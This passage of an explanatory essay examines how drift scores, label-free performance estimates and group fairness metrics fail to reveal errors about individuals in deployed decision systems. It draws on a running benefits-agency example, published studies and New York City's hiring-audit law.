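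They also report cases in which the median error stayed fairly low while the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widened. Each point in their charts is the average squared error of a whole simulated deployment, relative to the error when the model was new. The percentiles therefore compare deployments with lower and higher average error, and provide little evidence about easy and hard cases within one deployment. The 75th percentile also isn't very extreme. The study leaves open whether the most serious individual errors grow faster than the average error as a model ages.

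In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared drift scores directly with the errors of models that flag toxic online comments. They measured drift in the text with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is related to PSI but always finite, and set the alarm at 0.30. One test used later comments from the same source, and the other used a different collection that people had written to be hard for such models.

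| Test | Drift score (alarm at 0.30) | Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments, same source | 0.078 | up 1.2 points, to 7.7% |
| Different, deliberately difficult comments | 0.280 | up 13.1 points, to 15.9% |

Neither shift set off the alarm, although the model was right only 56% of the time in the second test. The drift score ranked the two shifts correctly, and a threshold of 0.25 would have caught the worse one, but no one had an obvious reason to pick 0.25 in advance. Xin and colleagues describe their thresholds as operating choices, not universal constants. The first shift would have needed a threshold about a quarter as high as the one they used. In that test, a monitor for attacks on people's identity did raise an alarm, but it needed human annotations of the comments.

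A drift alarm can correctly detect a change in the data that has no effect on a model's decisions. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two published models that look for conditions such as an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Each model first turns an image into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and then computes its answers from that list. Some changes to the list cancel out exactly in the last step. The researchers made six such changes, and every answer stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places. A drift monitor on the internal representation raised an alarm for all six, while a monitor on the model's outputs raised none.

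They then altered the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring or rotating them. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. They also tested whether the size of the drift predicted the harm, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Drift in the representation predicted harm no better than assuming the average harm seen under other kinds of alteration. The average shift in the model's predicted probabilities was a much better predictor, cutting the typical error in predicting harm by about half.

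That result depends on the definition of harm. When Badea and colleagues defined harm by how well the models ranked patients, drift in the representation was the best predictor, and the shift in probabilities was a worse predictor than the simple average. Both models performed slightly below the quality standard the team had set beforehand. In a follow-up with two better models, the representation monitor again raised alarms for changes that affected no answer. It raised none for the six changes designed to shift the answers, including four larger ones that worsened the Brier score.

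*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged and found that performance alone was a poor proxy for data drift. A new disease could have appeared in a hospital's images while its overall accuracy changed little. How well the study's drift detectors worked depended heavily on sample size and on which patients were in the sample.

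### Drift scores as alarms for broken data

Drift metrics are more useful as fault alarms. Naveed and colleagues list wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data among the causes of bad predictions, and trace them to bugs in data pipelines or to missing constraints on what a system accepts. Some of these faults cause very large drift. Suppose a software update makes the agency's form send annual income in the field for monthly income. Each entry is still a plausible number, so it would pass a format check. But if 97% of claimants land in the top band, the PSI jumps to about 5. The agency could detect this on the first day, from about 3,300 claims. If it waited six months for audits, it would make 600,000 decisions before finding the fault.

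The calculation is fast. In the X-ray study, each monitoring signal took less than seven milliseconds to compute for a window of 200 images, after the model had processed them.

Drift tests can also be faster than tests based on observed errors, even when outcomes arrive quickly. A supply-chain forecasting system, also called *DriftGuard* (2026) but unrelated to the one for toxic comments, used both. The statistical tests on the data detected drift in 6 days, while the detector based on forecast errors took 12, but the statistical tests gave more false alarms. Requiring several detectors to agree reduced unnecessary retraining to about once a month.

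False alarms lead to wasted retraining, and Singh notes that engineers who receive too many begin to ignore or disable the alerts. An agency that mainly wants to catch broken data can avoid many false alarms by setting a high threshold. A PSI threshold of 1 would still catch the mistake with annual incomes, but ordinary seasonal changes in who applies would rarely reach it.

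## Can error be estimated before the true outcomes are known?

The agency won't know its March error rate until audits and appeals are finished, around September. Several methods are designed to estimate that rate sooner, unlike drift scores, which measure changes in the data, and some work well. But any estimate made without true outcomes depends on an assumption about how records relate to outcomes, and the agency can't fully check that assumption without those outcomes.

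### Why outcomes arrive late or never

The wait for the true outcome depends on what the system predicts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, a company learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a borrower may default months after the lending decision. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years in medicine.

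A monitor that works when true outcomes are known immediately can fail when they arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a deteriorating model and an alarm that goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, falls by more than 5%. With instant outcomes, the alarm went off soon after the model began to deteriorate. It never went off during the simulation when outcomes were delayed by months to years, as is usual in mental health care.

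Other outcomes are never observed because of the decision itself. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial can't find out whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two forms of it. In the first, the answer exists but is not observed. A claimant whom an agency refuses is still either eligible or not, and an auditor could find out which. In the second, the decision prevents there from being an outcome at all, as when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant can neither repay nor default.

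The missing outcomes can bias the average. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that tests of lending models on approved applicants misrepresent their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), such figures may overstate accuracy where it matters most. If the benefits agency audited only the people it pays, it would report the 1.4% error rate of its approvals instead of the overall 2%.

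### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Suppose the agency's fraud screen, which made 5,000 errors in 100,000 claims, flags a claim if, and only if, the bank account belongs to someone other than the claimant. It used to flag 5,900 claims. This month it flagged 11,800, and nobody has investigated them yet.

One possibility is covariate shift, which here would mean that more people are using a relative's account and a flagged claim is as likely to be honest as before. Another is *label shift*, in which outcomes become more or less common but the records of people with each outcome look the same as before. In this case, there would be more fraud, but the screen would still flag 95% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones.

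| | Wrong flags | Missed frauds | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it is covariate shift | 9,900 | 47 | 9.9% |
| If it is label shift | 4,622 | 378 | 5.0% |

The error rate has either doubled or stayed the same, and this month's records are identical in both cases. If the agency also allows for concept shift, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in general in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose an analyst has complete knowledge of the past data, including outcomes, and of the new inputs. She can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data only if her assumptions leave exactly one possible relation between inputs and outcomes. The reason is that if two models give different answers for only one kind of record, the more accurate one gives the more common outcome for that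 kind. A method that could measure any model's accuracy would therefore also reveal the best answer for every record, which is the problem the agency built its model to solve. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can work for every type of shift.

### Reweighting past cases

If the shift is a covariate shift, the agency can reuse old cases whose outcomes it knows. It gives each old case a weight equal to the share of such cases now divided by their share in the reference period, and then calculates the average error with those weights. Suppose past error rates rose with income:

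| Declared monthly income | Past error rate | Reference share | March share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 1% | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 to 1,499 | 2% | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 1,500 to 1,999 | 3% | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 2,000 and over | 4% | 10% | 15% | 1.50 |

The old average was 2.0%, and the reweighted estimate for March is 2.25%. The audits later showed that the true figure was 2%, so the estimate would have been a little high, but the agency would have had it on 31 March.

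When records have dozens of fields instead of four income bands, analysts usually train a second model to distinguish old records from new ones and derive the weights from its predictions. The weights can become extreme, so Leest and colleagues capped them at 5 in their main experiments. Under that cap, a type of claim that has become ten times as common counts only five times as much. If the old data contain no students, weighting can't correct for their absence.

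Reweighting can also handle label shift, with weights based on outcomes instead of inputs, but the analyst must know which kind of shift has occurred. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) relaxes this requirement by letting outcomes and some of the features shift together. When both had shifted, its method estimated performance with less error than existing methods, though it still requires the assumption that the joint shift is limited.

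### Reading accuracy from confidence scores

A model's own scores also imply an error rate. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the formulas of confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), a method in the open-source monitoring library NannyML. In the agency's terms:

expected wrongful approvals = sum of (1 − score) over all approved claims

expected wrongful refusals = sum of the scores over all refused claims

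Approving the woman with irregular shifts, who scored 0.91, adds 0.09 to the expected number of wrongful approvals. Refusing an applicant who scored 0.30 adds 0.30 to the expected number of wrongful refusals. The estimated error rate is the sum of these two expected numbers divided by 100,000.

This works if the scores are calibrated on the new data. When the income limit rises in April, the scores don't change, so the method still predicts about 2,000 errors when there are actually 12,000. Solozobov points out that such estimates usually make a model look better than it is after concept shift, which is when the operator most needs an accurate figure. He also tested a combination of label-free signals on about 590,000 transactions, with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. It detected changes in the inputs every time but missed concept shift that left the inputs unchanged.

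Garg and colleagues propose a variant called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't assume the confidence scores are accurate. The analyst chooses a threshold so that the share of past decisions with confidence below it equals the past error rate. If 2% of past decisions were wrong, and 2% had a confidence below 0.85, the threshold is 0.85. If 3% of April's decisions fall below 0.85, the estimated error rate for April is 3%. Across image and language datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

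The method estimates how many decisions are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones. A calibrated model is right on four out of five of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence, so some of the 3,000 decisions below the threshold will be right and some of those above it will be wrong.

Results also depend on how the analyst measures confidence. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a test on cardiac data with artificial shifts, restricted to the two rarest classes. With the model's highest class probability as the measure, accuracy estimates from unadjusted confidence were off by an average of 15.1 percentage points, and those from ATC by 3.2. With energy as the measure, the average errors were 62.3 points for unadjusted confidence and 18.8 for ATC.

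### Measuring disagreement between models

Models that fit the same past data equally well tend to agree on familiar cases and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. A rise in disagreement can therefore be a sign of trouble, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a monitor called D3M, which works in three steps.

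1. **Train.** The analyst trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The average over that range gives the deployed model's answer, and random draws from it give alternative answers.
2. **Record the normal range.** She draws a batch of past cases that the network did not train on. For this batch she generates 5,000 alternative sets of answers, counts how often each set differs from the deployed model's answers, and keeps the highest disagreement rate. She repeats this with 1,000 batches, which gives 1,000 maximum rates.
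3. **Deploy.** She calculates the maximum disagreement rate in the same way for a new batch of the same size. If it is at or above a high quantile of the 1,000 recorded rates, such as the 90th percentile, the monitor raises an alarm.

If the data haven't changed, a threshold at the 90th percentile gives a false alarm in about one batch out of ten. An agency that tested a batch every day would get about three false alarms a month.

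Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three benchmarks in which the model was known to perform worse on the new data. The heart disease data came from new hospitals, the photographs from a new collection similar to the original, and the tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The table gives the share of batches in which D3M detected the drop in performance.

| Cases in the batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
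|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With batches of only 50 heart disease cases, the monitor's detection rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. A simple test of whether a classifier could tell old patients from new ones detected the problem 98% of the time. The table also leaves out some failures, because Nguyen and colleagues kept training until they had ten runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on unused reference data, and counted only those. A hospital could apply the same check before launch, but it might have to train the monitor several times before it passed.

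The hospital test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on older records and followed it through half-year periods from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M gave few false alarms compared with the other methods. In another, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, then mixed in patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew. D3M detected the fall, but so did all the other methods, so its advantage in these data was that it gave fewer false alarms when the patients changed without affecting performance.

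The proof that links disagreement to error assumes that the correct answer for a given record hasn't changed. The new income limit violates that assumption, and the models would disagree no more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M can fail without any concept shift. If the plausible models already disagree with the deployed one at least as much on old data as on new data, D3M's chance of detecting a real deterioration is about as low as its false alarm rate, however large the batch. A more accurate deployed model makes this failure less likely.

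### One visible drift with two causes

Leest and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice of assumption. They used data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will churn, meaning they will not renew. They measured the model's performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of actual churners the model finds.

In one scenario, the share of customers who listened less grew. In another, customers listened as much as before, but a database join failed and the system recorded zero activity for a random half of them. Recorded activity drops in both, so a drift dashboard could look much the same. The third scenario combined the two changes.

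The researchers compared reweighting with *optimal transport*, a method that *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses to estimate performance. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one so that the records have to move as little as possible overall, and then gives the new record the old one's outcome. The baseline simply assumes that the F1 score hasn't changed. These were the average errors in the estimated score:

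| What changed | Baseline | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed data join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting treats a customer with zero recorded activity like past customers who really had stopped listening, many of whom left. This is right when behaviour has changed, but after a failed join, many of the zeros belong to active customers who will probably renew, so the estimate is wrong. Optimal transport assumes that the change distorted the records without affecting outcomes. That suits the failed join, but when customers really do listen less, it assigns them the outcomes of people who listened more. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

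Optimal transport can work well in other settings, such as radar detection. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that a transport-based performance estimate had errors mostly below 0.1 and was less sensitive than average confidence to shifts in the mix of predicted classes.

Leest and colleagues' remedy is to find out what changed. Data systems often log whether a join succeeded or how old a figure is. Engineers can use those logs to reproduce the fault in old cases with known outcomes, then reweight the cases using only the fields the fault didn't affect. On the churn data with missing values, this combined method's estimate of the F1 score was off by 6.8 points out of 100 on average, compared with 9.9 for reweighting alone and 11.2 for the baseline. For loan defaults with missing values, however, the baseline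 was off by 2.9 points and the combined method by 3.4. The researchers had also introduced the faults themselves, so in these tests they knew exactly which ones to reproduce.

They then followed a churn model for 12 weeks, with outcomes arriving after 37 days. The combined method was more accurate on average than reweighting, but it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled. The cause is unknown. An operator would not have had the outcomes that revealed the fall until after week 12.

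### Adding a few true outcomes

An agency can avoid most of these assumptions by having people check a random sample of decisions. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance. The second test needs true outcomes. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

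A valid test limits false alarms, but it can still miss a serious decline if the sample is small. Suppose the agency's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the agency tolerates a rise of one percentage point, and auditors check 300 random decisions. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, the test can signal a decline only if the sample contains at least 15 errors. With a true error rate of 4%, the sample will contain that many only about 22% of the time.

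*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small sample of true outcomes with many predicted ones to estimate error more precisely than the sample alone would allow. Suppose auditors check 500 random claims from April, and a second model predicts what the right answer is for every claim. The deployed system's answers differ from the second model's on 3.0% of the unaudited claims. On the audited claims, they differ 17 times (3.4%), but the auditors find only 12 errors (2.4%). Counting disagreements as errors therefore overstates the error rate by about one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 3.0 − 1.0, or 2.0%.

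The correction removes the second model's bias on average, however bad that model is, though a better model makes the estimate more precise. The monitor then calculates a lower confidence limit on the *running risk*, the average error risk over all periods since launch. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit on the original risk plus the tolerance.

The guarantee limits false alarms. If the running risk never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most a level the operator chooses. Zhang and colleagues set this level at 25% in most of their experiments. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, but the monitor needs some true outcomes from random cases in every period. If those outcomes take six months to arrive, the warning is delayed by six months too.

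There is no matching guarantee that an alarm will come quickly. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the monitor received one true outcome and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The running risk crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760. A monitor that used only the true outcomes raised its alarm at about step 800, and one that used none raised no alarm during the test. In another test, on a language model answering questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using true outcomes alone.

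Averaging over the whole period since launch adds to the delay. Suppose the agency tolerates a rise of one percentage point, and its error rate stays at 2% for a year and then jumps to 6%. The running average doesn't pass 3% until the fifth month after the jump, and by then the agency has made more than 24,000 wrong decisions at the new rate. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for persistent decline in performance, and other methods test the current risk instead.

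Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether the joint distribution of features and correct answers has changed, to catch a decline confined to one group. The test could detect that errors have moved from one group of patients to another while overall accuracy stayed the same. They list identifying the affected group as an open problem.

The methods in this section can at best give the agency an earlier or more precise estimate of a batch average, and even an exact average doesn't determine the risk for a single claim. Confidence-based estimation assigns a probability to every claim, but calibration constrains only averages, so the total can be right even when the individual probabilities are wrong.

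## Does passing a fairness test limit errors about individuals?

Most fairness tests measure a gap between groups, and that gap can be zero at any level of error. For example, it is zero whether a system wrongly refuses 1% of the eligible people in each of two groups or 90%. Some fairness metrics limit a group's average error when combined with other figures, but none of them limits the error risk of an individual member of the group.

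### What each metric allows

Demographic parity uses one number per group, the share s of its members who are approved. Let p be the share who are eligible, and h the share who are both eligible and approved. The agency has then wrongly approved s − h of the group and wrongly refused p − h, so the group's error rate is s + p − 2h.

The overlap h can be at most the smaller of s and p. It can't be negative, and if s and p add up to more than 100%, it has to be at least the excess. This gives

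|s − p| ≤ error rate ≤ the smaller of (s + p) and (2 − s − p)

| Group | Eligible, p | Approved, s | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A in March | 80% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Group B in March | 65% | 65% | 0% | 70% |
| A group with even shares | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The agency's actual error rate was 2% in both groups, but nobody could have calculated it from the approval and eligibility rates alone. If half of each group is eligible and the agency approves half of each group, its decisions satisfy demographic parity perfectly whether every decision is right or every decision is wrong.

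When groups differ in eligibility, parity makes some errors unavoidable. Suppose the agency closed its 15-point gap by approving 80% of both groups. Only 65% of group B is eligible, so at least 15% of decisions in that group would be wrong. That minimum is 6,000 wrong decisions a month, three times the current total, and no other common approval rate would lower it.

Equalized odds is stricter, but it doesn't limit error either. A group's error rate is

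p × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate

If the agency approves 60% of eligible claimants and 40% of ineligible ones in both groups, equalized odds holds exactly and 40% of the decisions in each group are wrong, whatever p is. Tossing a coin for each claim would also pass, as would a system that refused every eligible claimant and approved every ineligible one. An auditor can reveal each group's average error by publishing the two approval rates along with p, but not by publishing only the gaps between groups in those rates.

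A model's scores can also be calibrated within each group when its error rate is high. If the model gave all 40,000 claimants in group B a score of 0.65, their scores would be calibrated, since 65% of them are eligible. But the agency approves only claimants who score above 0.80, so it would refuse everyone in the group, and 65% of those decisions would be wrong.

The exception is *overall accuracy equality*, which requires the same error rate in every group. If the overall rate is 2%, each group's rate must also be 2%. For a small group, this is a much tighter limit than the overall average sets alone. The agency's March figures meet the criterion for groups A and B, though the risk could still vary within each group.

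### Choosing the wrong people from a group

A system can satisfy parity by choosing well in one group and badly in another. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, recount an example from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork and colleagues, 2012) in which an organisation selects the qualified members of one group and the unqualified members of another. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and an employer interviews the 50 qualified applicants from the first group and the 50 unqualified applicants from the second. The selection rates are equal, but the employer is right about everyone in the first group and wrong about everyone in the second.

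This can happen unintentionally. A model might recognise good applicants in the group that supplied most of its training data but do little better than guess in the other. If the employer then adjusts the cut-offs so that both groups have the same selection rate, the dashboard shows parity, but qualified people in the second group still have only about an even chance of an interview.

Errors can also hide where two attributes meet, as in the study of warfarin doses. Suppose a system makes these errors in four groups of equal size:

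| | Citizens | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0% | 4% |
| Men | 4% | 0% |

If women, men, citizens and non-citizens all have an average error rate of 2%, a test of one attribute at a time finds no difference. Dentcheva and Tian cite work showing that a model can be fair on each attribute and maximally unfair across groups formed by combining attributes. Some guarantees cover many overlapping groups, but they still apply only to group averages.

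As an alternative, Dwork and colleagues proposed *individual fairness*, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. They expressed it as a Lipschitz condition, which limits the difference between two people's treatment, such as their chances of approval, to a fixed multiple of the distance between them on a task-specific measure of similarity. Someone has to choose that measure, and people may disagree about whether a claimant with two part-time jobs resembles one with a single full-time job.

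Individual fairness does not limit error either. An agency that refused everyone would satisfy the condition because it would treat all claimants identically, but with 74% of claimants eligible, 74% of its decisions would be wrong. An accurate system can also violate the condition if it has a sharp cut-off, because claimants who score 0.799 and 0.801 may be almost identical and get opposite decisions.

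### Equally fair models that disagree about people

Two models can have the same accuracy and fairness scores and still make different decisions about the same person, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. It matters here because an organisation usually trains several candidate models and deploys one, often with no reason to prefer it to the others.

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, asked whether correcting models for group fairness makes their individual predictions more consistent. In one experiment, they trained models to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The models mostly gave each student the same prediction. The researchers then applied a method that reduced the gap in equalized odds with a small loss of accuracy, but it made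 predictions for individual students less consistent. About half the students got consistent predictions across seeds, while for 20% the prediction was close to a coin flip.

A coin-flip prediction is wrong half the time, whatever the true outcome is. Each of those students therefore faces an error risk of about 50% before anyone picks a seed. They make up a fifth of the students and contribute about ten percentage points to the average error, but neither the accuracy figure nor the fairness figure shows that so much of the error falls on them.

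The pattern appeared again in data from Brazil's college entrance exam. Correcting the models for fairness reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, scores became steadier for half the candidates and much less steady for the other half. This damage can be avoided, since a third method produced models that agreed on about 90% of candidates. Models with tight and loose fairness constraints were about equally arbitrary, and both differed from the uncorrected models.

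A fairness requirement can create disagreement among the most accurate acceptable models, even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues give a simple example in which a model approves everyone who scores above a cut-off on a single scale. Without the requirement, the most accurate cut-off is 0, with no ties, and its equalized odds gap is 0.15. If the rules allow a gap of at most 0.1, two different cut-offs tie for the highest accuracy and have the same gap. Anyone who scores between them is approved under one and refused under the other.

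They also prove how bad the disagreement can get. Take two or more models, m in all, each with error rate ε and exactly the same error rate in every group. The share of people who get conflicting decisions from them can be as high as

the smaller of 100% and m × ε

In the proof, each model is wrong about a different set of people, made up of the same proportion of every group, and the sets don't overlap until there are too many models to avoid it. At an error rate of 2%, two models can disagree on 4% of claimants, and 50 models can disagree on all of them, with each claimant getting a wrong answer from exactly one model. If the agency picked one of the 50 at random, every claimant would face a 2% risk of a wrong decision before the draw. After it, 2,000 of the month's 100,000 claimants would be certain to get one.

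This result is a worst case, because the proof allows any model. It also requires groups large enough to have equal error rates. Models trained on the same data tend to make many of the same mistakes, so they should conflict on far fewer people. Still, the result means that accuracy and equal treatment of groups are not enough to show that a person's decision didn't depend on which model the agency happened to pick.

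*When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) examined whose decisions change when an organisation replaces a biased model with a fairer one. The study applied several correction methods to five standard datasets, tuning them to reach similar accuracy and fairness. In every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decisions were changed by at least one method had them changed by all the methods. One unusual method can shrink this overlap, but repeated runs of a single method can also change different people's decisions. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, one method changed an average of 16.5% of predictions per run, but only 1.5% of people had their prediction changed in all ten runs. Another method, which involves no randomness, changed the same 13.6% every time.

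Krco and colleagues also point out that a model can close a gap by refusing more people in the favoured group or by approving more in the other group. In their illustration, two models have identical accuracy and fairness scores, but one approves one-third of applicants and the other approves two-thirds.

Long and colleagues' remedy is to average the scores of several models. They prove that, as the number of models grows, two separately built averages become less and less likely to differ much for a given person. The proven limit is loose, and with equal weights it takes nearly 900 models to guarantee that the chance of a difference of 0.1 or more is below 5%. In the experiments, 17 models on one dataset and 30 on the other were enough to make scores as steady as those of the uncorrected models. The averaged models also remained fair, although there is no proof that they always will. Training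 that many copies may be impractical for a large model. Steady scores can also be wrong, and the agency will keep refusing an eligible claimant if her average always comes out at 0.79.

### The same model on different computers

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the trained model, records, cut-off and audit code fixed and changed only how the computer carried out the calculation. They used public data to predict income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. The main comparison covered 204,204 yes-or-no decisions made by a small language model.

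Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as the more precise 64-bit reference on all three types of graphics processor (GPU) tested. TF32, a faster setting that some widely used software turns on by default, keeps only about three significant digits of the numbers it multiplies. Switching to it changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another. About 22 of the changes were the same on both, so which people were affected depended partly on the hardware. Repeated runs on each GPU gave identical decisions, which rules out random variation between runs as the cause.

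All the changed decisions were close to the cut-off, because a small numerical error can change a decision only if it is at least as large as the distance between the score and the cut-off. An agency could use this distance to find the claimants whose decisions might depend on the machine, but a fairness report does not list them.

The change to TF32 reversed none of the fairness verdicts that Zhang and Chu had planned to check. When they weighted the census records to represent the population, the change reversed one verdict by raising the gap in selection rates between men and women from 0.04999 to just above their tolerance of 0.05. They conclude that ordinary changes in arithmetic do not routinely overturn audits.

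Cheaper ways of running a model had larger effects. One popular option, FP8, stores many of the numbers in eight bits. It changed 3,654 of the small model's decisions, about 90 times as many as TF32, and still no verdict under the four-fifths rule changed. A second, larger language model classified 20,000 people as employed or not, with these results for men and women:

| | 32-bit reference | FP8 |
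|---|---|---|
| People selected | 44.7% | 54.4% |
| Gap in selection rates | 5.67 points (fail) | 4.17 points (pass) |
| Equalized odds gap | 5.15 points (fail) | 3.94 points (pass) |
| Gap in selection rates, same number selected | 5.67 points (fail) | 5.41 points (fail) |
| Equalized odds gap, same number selected | 5.15 points (fail) | 4.81 points (pass) |

With FP8, at least 1,900 people got a different answer, and the model went from failing both tests to passing both. Zhang and Chu warn against concluding that FP8 is fairer. When they set the cut-offs so that both versions selected the same number of people, the model again failed the test on selection rates, and the change in the equalized odds gap was small enough to be due to chance. With population weights, the reference version already passed the equalized odds test. FP8 also alters the model's stored weights and ran on different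 software from the reference version, so the arithmetic alone may not explain the result.

Zhang and Chu set other limits on the finding. The 0.05 tolerance was their own diagnostic standard, the data came from public files, and they observed no real hiring or care decisions. At the cut-offs fixed in advance, the only pass-or-fail verdicts that changed were ones the sample was already too small to settle. Retraining a model with a new seed also changed audit results more than changing the arithmetic did. But a change of hardware or number format can come after the audit, when the organisation believes it is still running the model that passed. Zhang and Chu propose that auditors list the permitted configurations beforehand and report how much each verdict varies among them. They note that New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools don't mention numerical precision.

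### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, and calls "disparate impact audit" a better term because the audits measure only one kind of bias, by race and sex. An auditor can calculate the required impact ratios without knowing whether any applicant could do the job.

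A hiring tool that picks applicants at random would pass a fairness test that compares selection rates between groups. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, 100 in each group are qualified, and the tool picks 10% of applicants at random. It selects about 100 people from each group, so the impact ratio is close to a perfect 1. But only about 10 of the people it selects from each group are qualified, and it rejects about 90 of the 100 qualified applicants in each group.

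According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students spent up to half an hour searching each of 391 employers' websites for an audit. Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in the city, 14 had posted one. Most of those audits showed tools within the four-fifths rule, but they are not a random sample of the tools in use. The low count doesn't establish how many employers broke the law, since an employer that uses no covered tool needs no audit.

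The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but more impact ratios would not show how often the tools reject qualified people.

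In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues more broadly against relying on bias audits, since many hiring tools may not work at all. When he wrote the essay in 2025, he knew of no vendor that had allowed an independent audit of *validity*, meaning whether the tool predicts what it is supposed to predict, such as job performance. He cites an investigation in which a tool that rates video interviews gave the same video a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. An audit by race and sex might never detect that fault, because applicants of every group can own bookshelves.

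Narayanan's other objection is that an audit during development can't help a person whom the system later wrongly accuses of fraud. She needs an explanation and a chance to appeal. He argues that organisations have been more willing to correct statistical disparities than to provide these protections, partly because appeals need staff and automation was supposed to save that cost.

Defenders of group metrics can reply that some harms are invisible in any single case. Suppose the agency's model wrongly refuses 1% of eligible claimants in most groups and 2% in one group with 26,000 eligible members. That group suffers about 520 wrongful refusals instead of 260. An official who reviewed one of those files would see an ordinary mistake and could correct it on appeal without learning that the group's error rate was double, because the pattern appears only when errors are counted by group. ProPublica's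 2016 investigation of COMPAS, the tool behind the dataset of defendants, compared errors by race and found that the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

Narayanan accepts much of this. He thinks fairness metrics are at best diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination, and that no one should treat them as constraints for a system to satisfy. He lists cases in which evidence of disparity led to changes, such as Amazon scrapping a résumé-screening tool and a British police force altering its risk assessments. But he thinks such cases are few, and that companies and governments would not have acted without public scrutiny or legal pressure.

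### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

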